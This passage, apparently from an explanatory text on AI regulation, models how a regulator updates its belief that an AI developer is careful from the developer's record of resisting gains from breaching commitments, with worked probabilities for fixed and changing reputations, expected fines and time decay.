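In that example the regulator knew that a reputation was worth 6. Suppose instead that it could be worth anything from 0 to 10 to a reckless developer, with every value equally likely. If a breach would gain a developer *g*, a fraction 1 − *g*/10 of reckless developers will comply. Careful developers always comply, so the likelihood ratio of compliance is 1/(1 − *g*/10).

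If each developer's reputation keeps the same value from year to year, only the largest temptation counts, because a reckless developer that resists 4 was sure to resist 1 and 2. If the value changes at random every year, each year is a separate test and the regulator can multiply the ratios. Starting from a belief of 0.5:

| Record | Belief if the reputation's value is fixed | Belief if it changes every year |
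|---|---|---|
| Ten years of resisting a gain of 1 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Three years of resisting 1, 2 and 4 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| One year of resisting 6 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| One year of resisting 8 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The truth probably lies between the two columns. A regulator that doesn't know where should trust one large sacrifice more than many small ones, because the large one is equally strong evidence wherever the truth lies.

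The regulator can also use the record to judge how large a gain the developer is likely to resist. If the reputation's value is fixed, a developer that has resisted gains of 1, 2 and 4 will certainly resist another gain of 4, but has a 25% chance of giving in to a gain of 8 and a 38% chance of giving in to 10 or more. The regulator's belief of 0.63 is just enough for the harm of 10 in the running example. If the new model could do twice the damage, the regulator would need a belief of 0.8.

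The gain a developer gave up is hard to measure. The regulator should subtract any penalty the developer expected. If a breach would have earned 8 but the developer expected to pay 5 in fines, its compliance shows only that it can resist a net gain of 3. As with Anthropic's delay of its first Claude model, the regulator should use the loss the developer expected at the time, not the developer's later estimate. Careful developers may also give in to very large temptations. Suppose only 80% of them would resist a gain of 8, compared with 20% of reckless ones. Resisting it would then raise the regulator's belief that the developer is careful only to 0.8, instead of the 0.83 it would reach if all careful developers resisted.

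The regulator can consider both how large a temptation was and how long ago the developer resisted it. Suppose one developer resisted a gain of 8 four years ago, another resisted a gain of 6 last year, and each developer's type has a 25% chance of being redrawn each year. The regulator's confidence in the first developer has fallen from 0.83 to 0.605, and its confidence in the second from 0.71 to 0.66, so resisting the smaller temptation more recently now counts for more. If neither faces another serious temptation in the coming year, the regulator should start overseeing the first developer and continue to leave the second alone.
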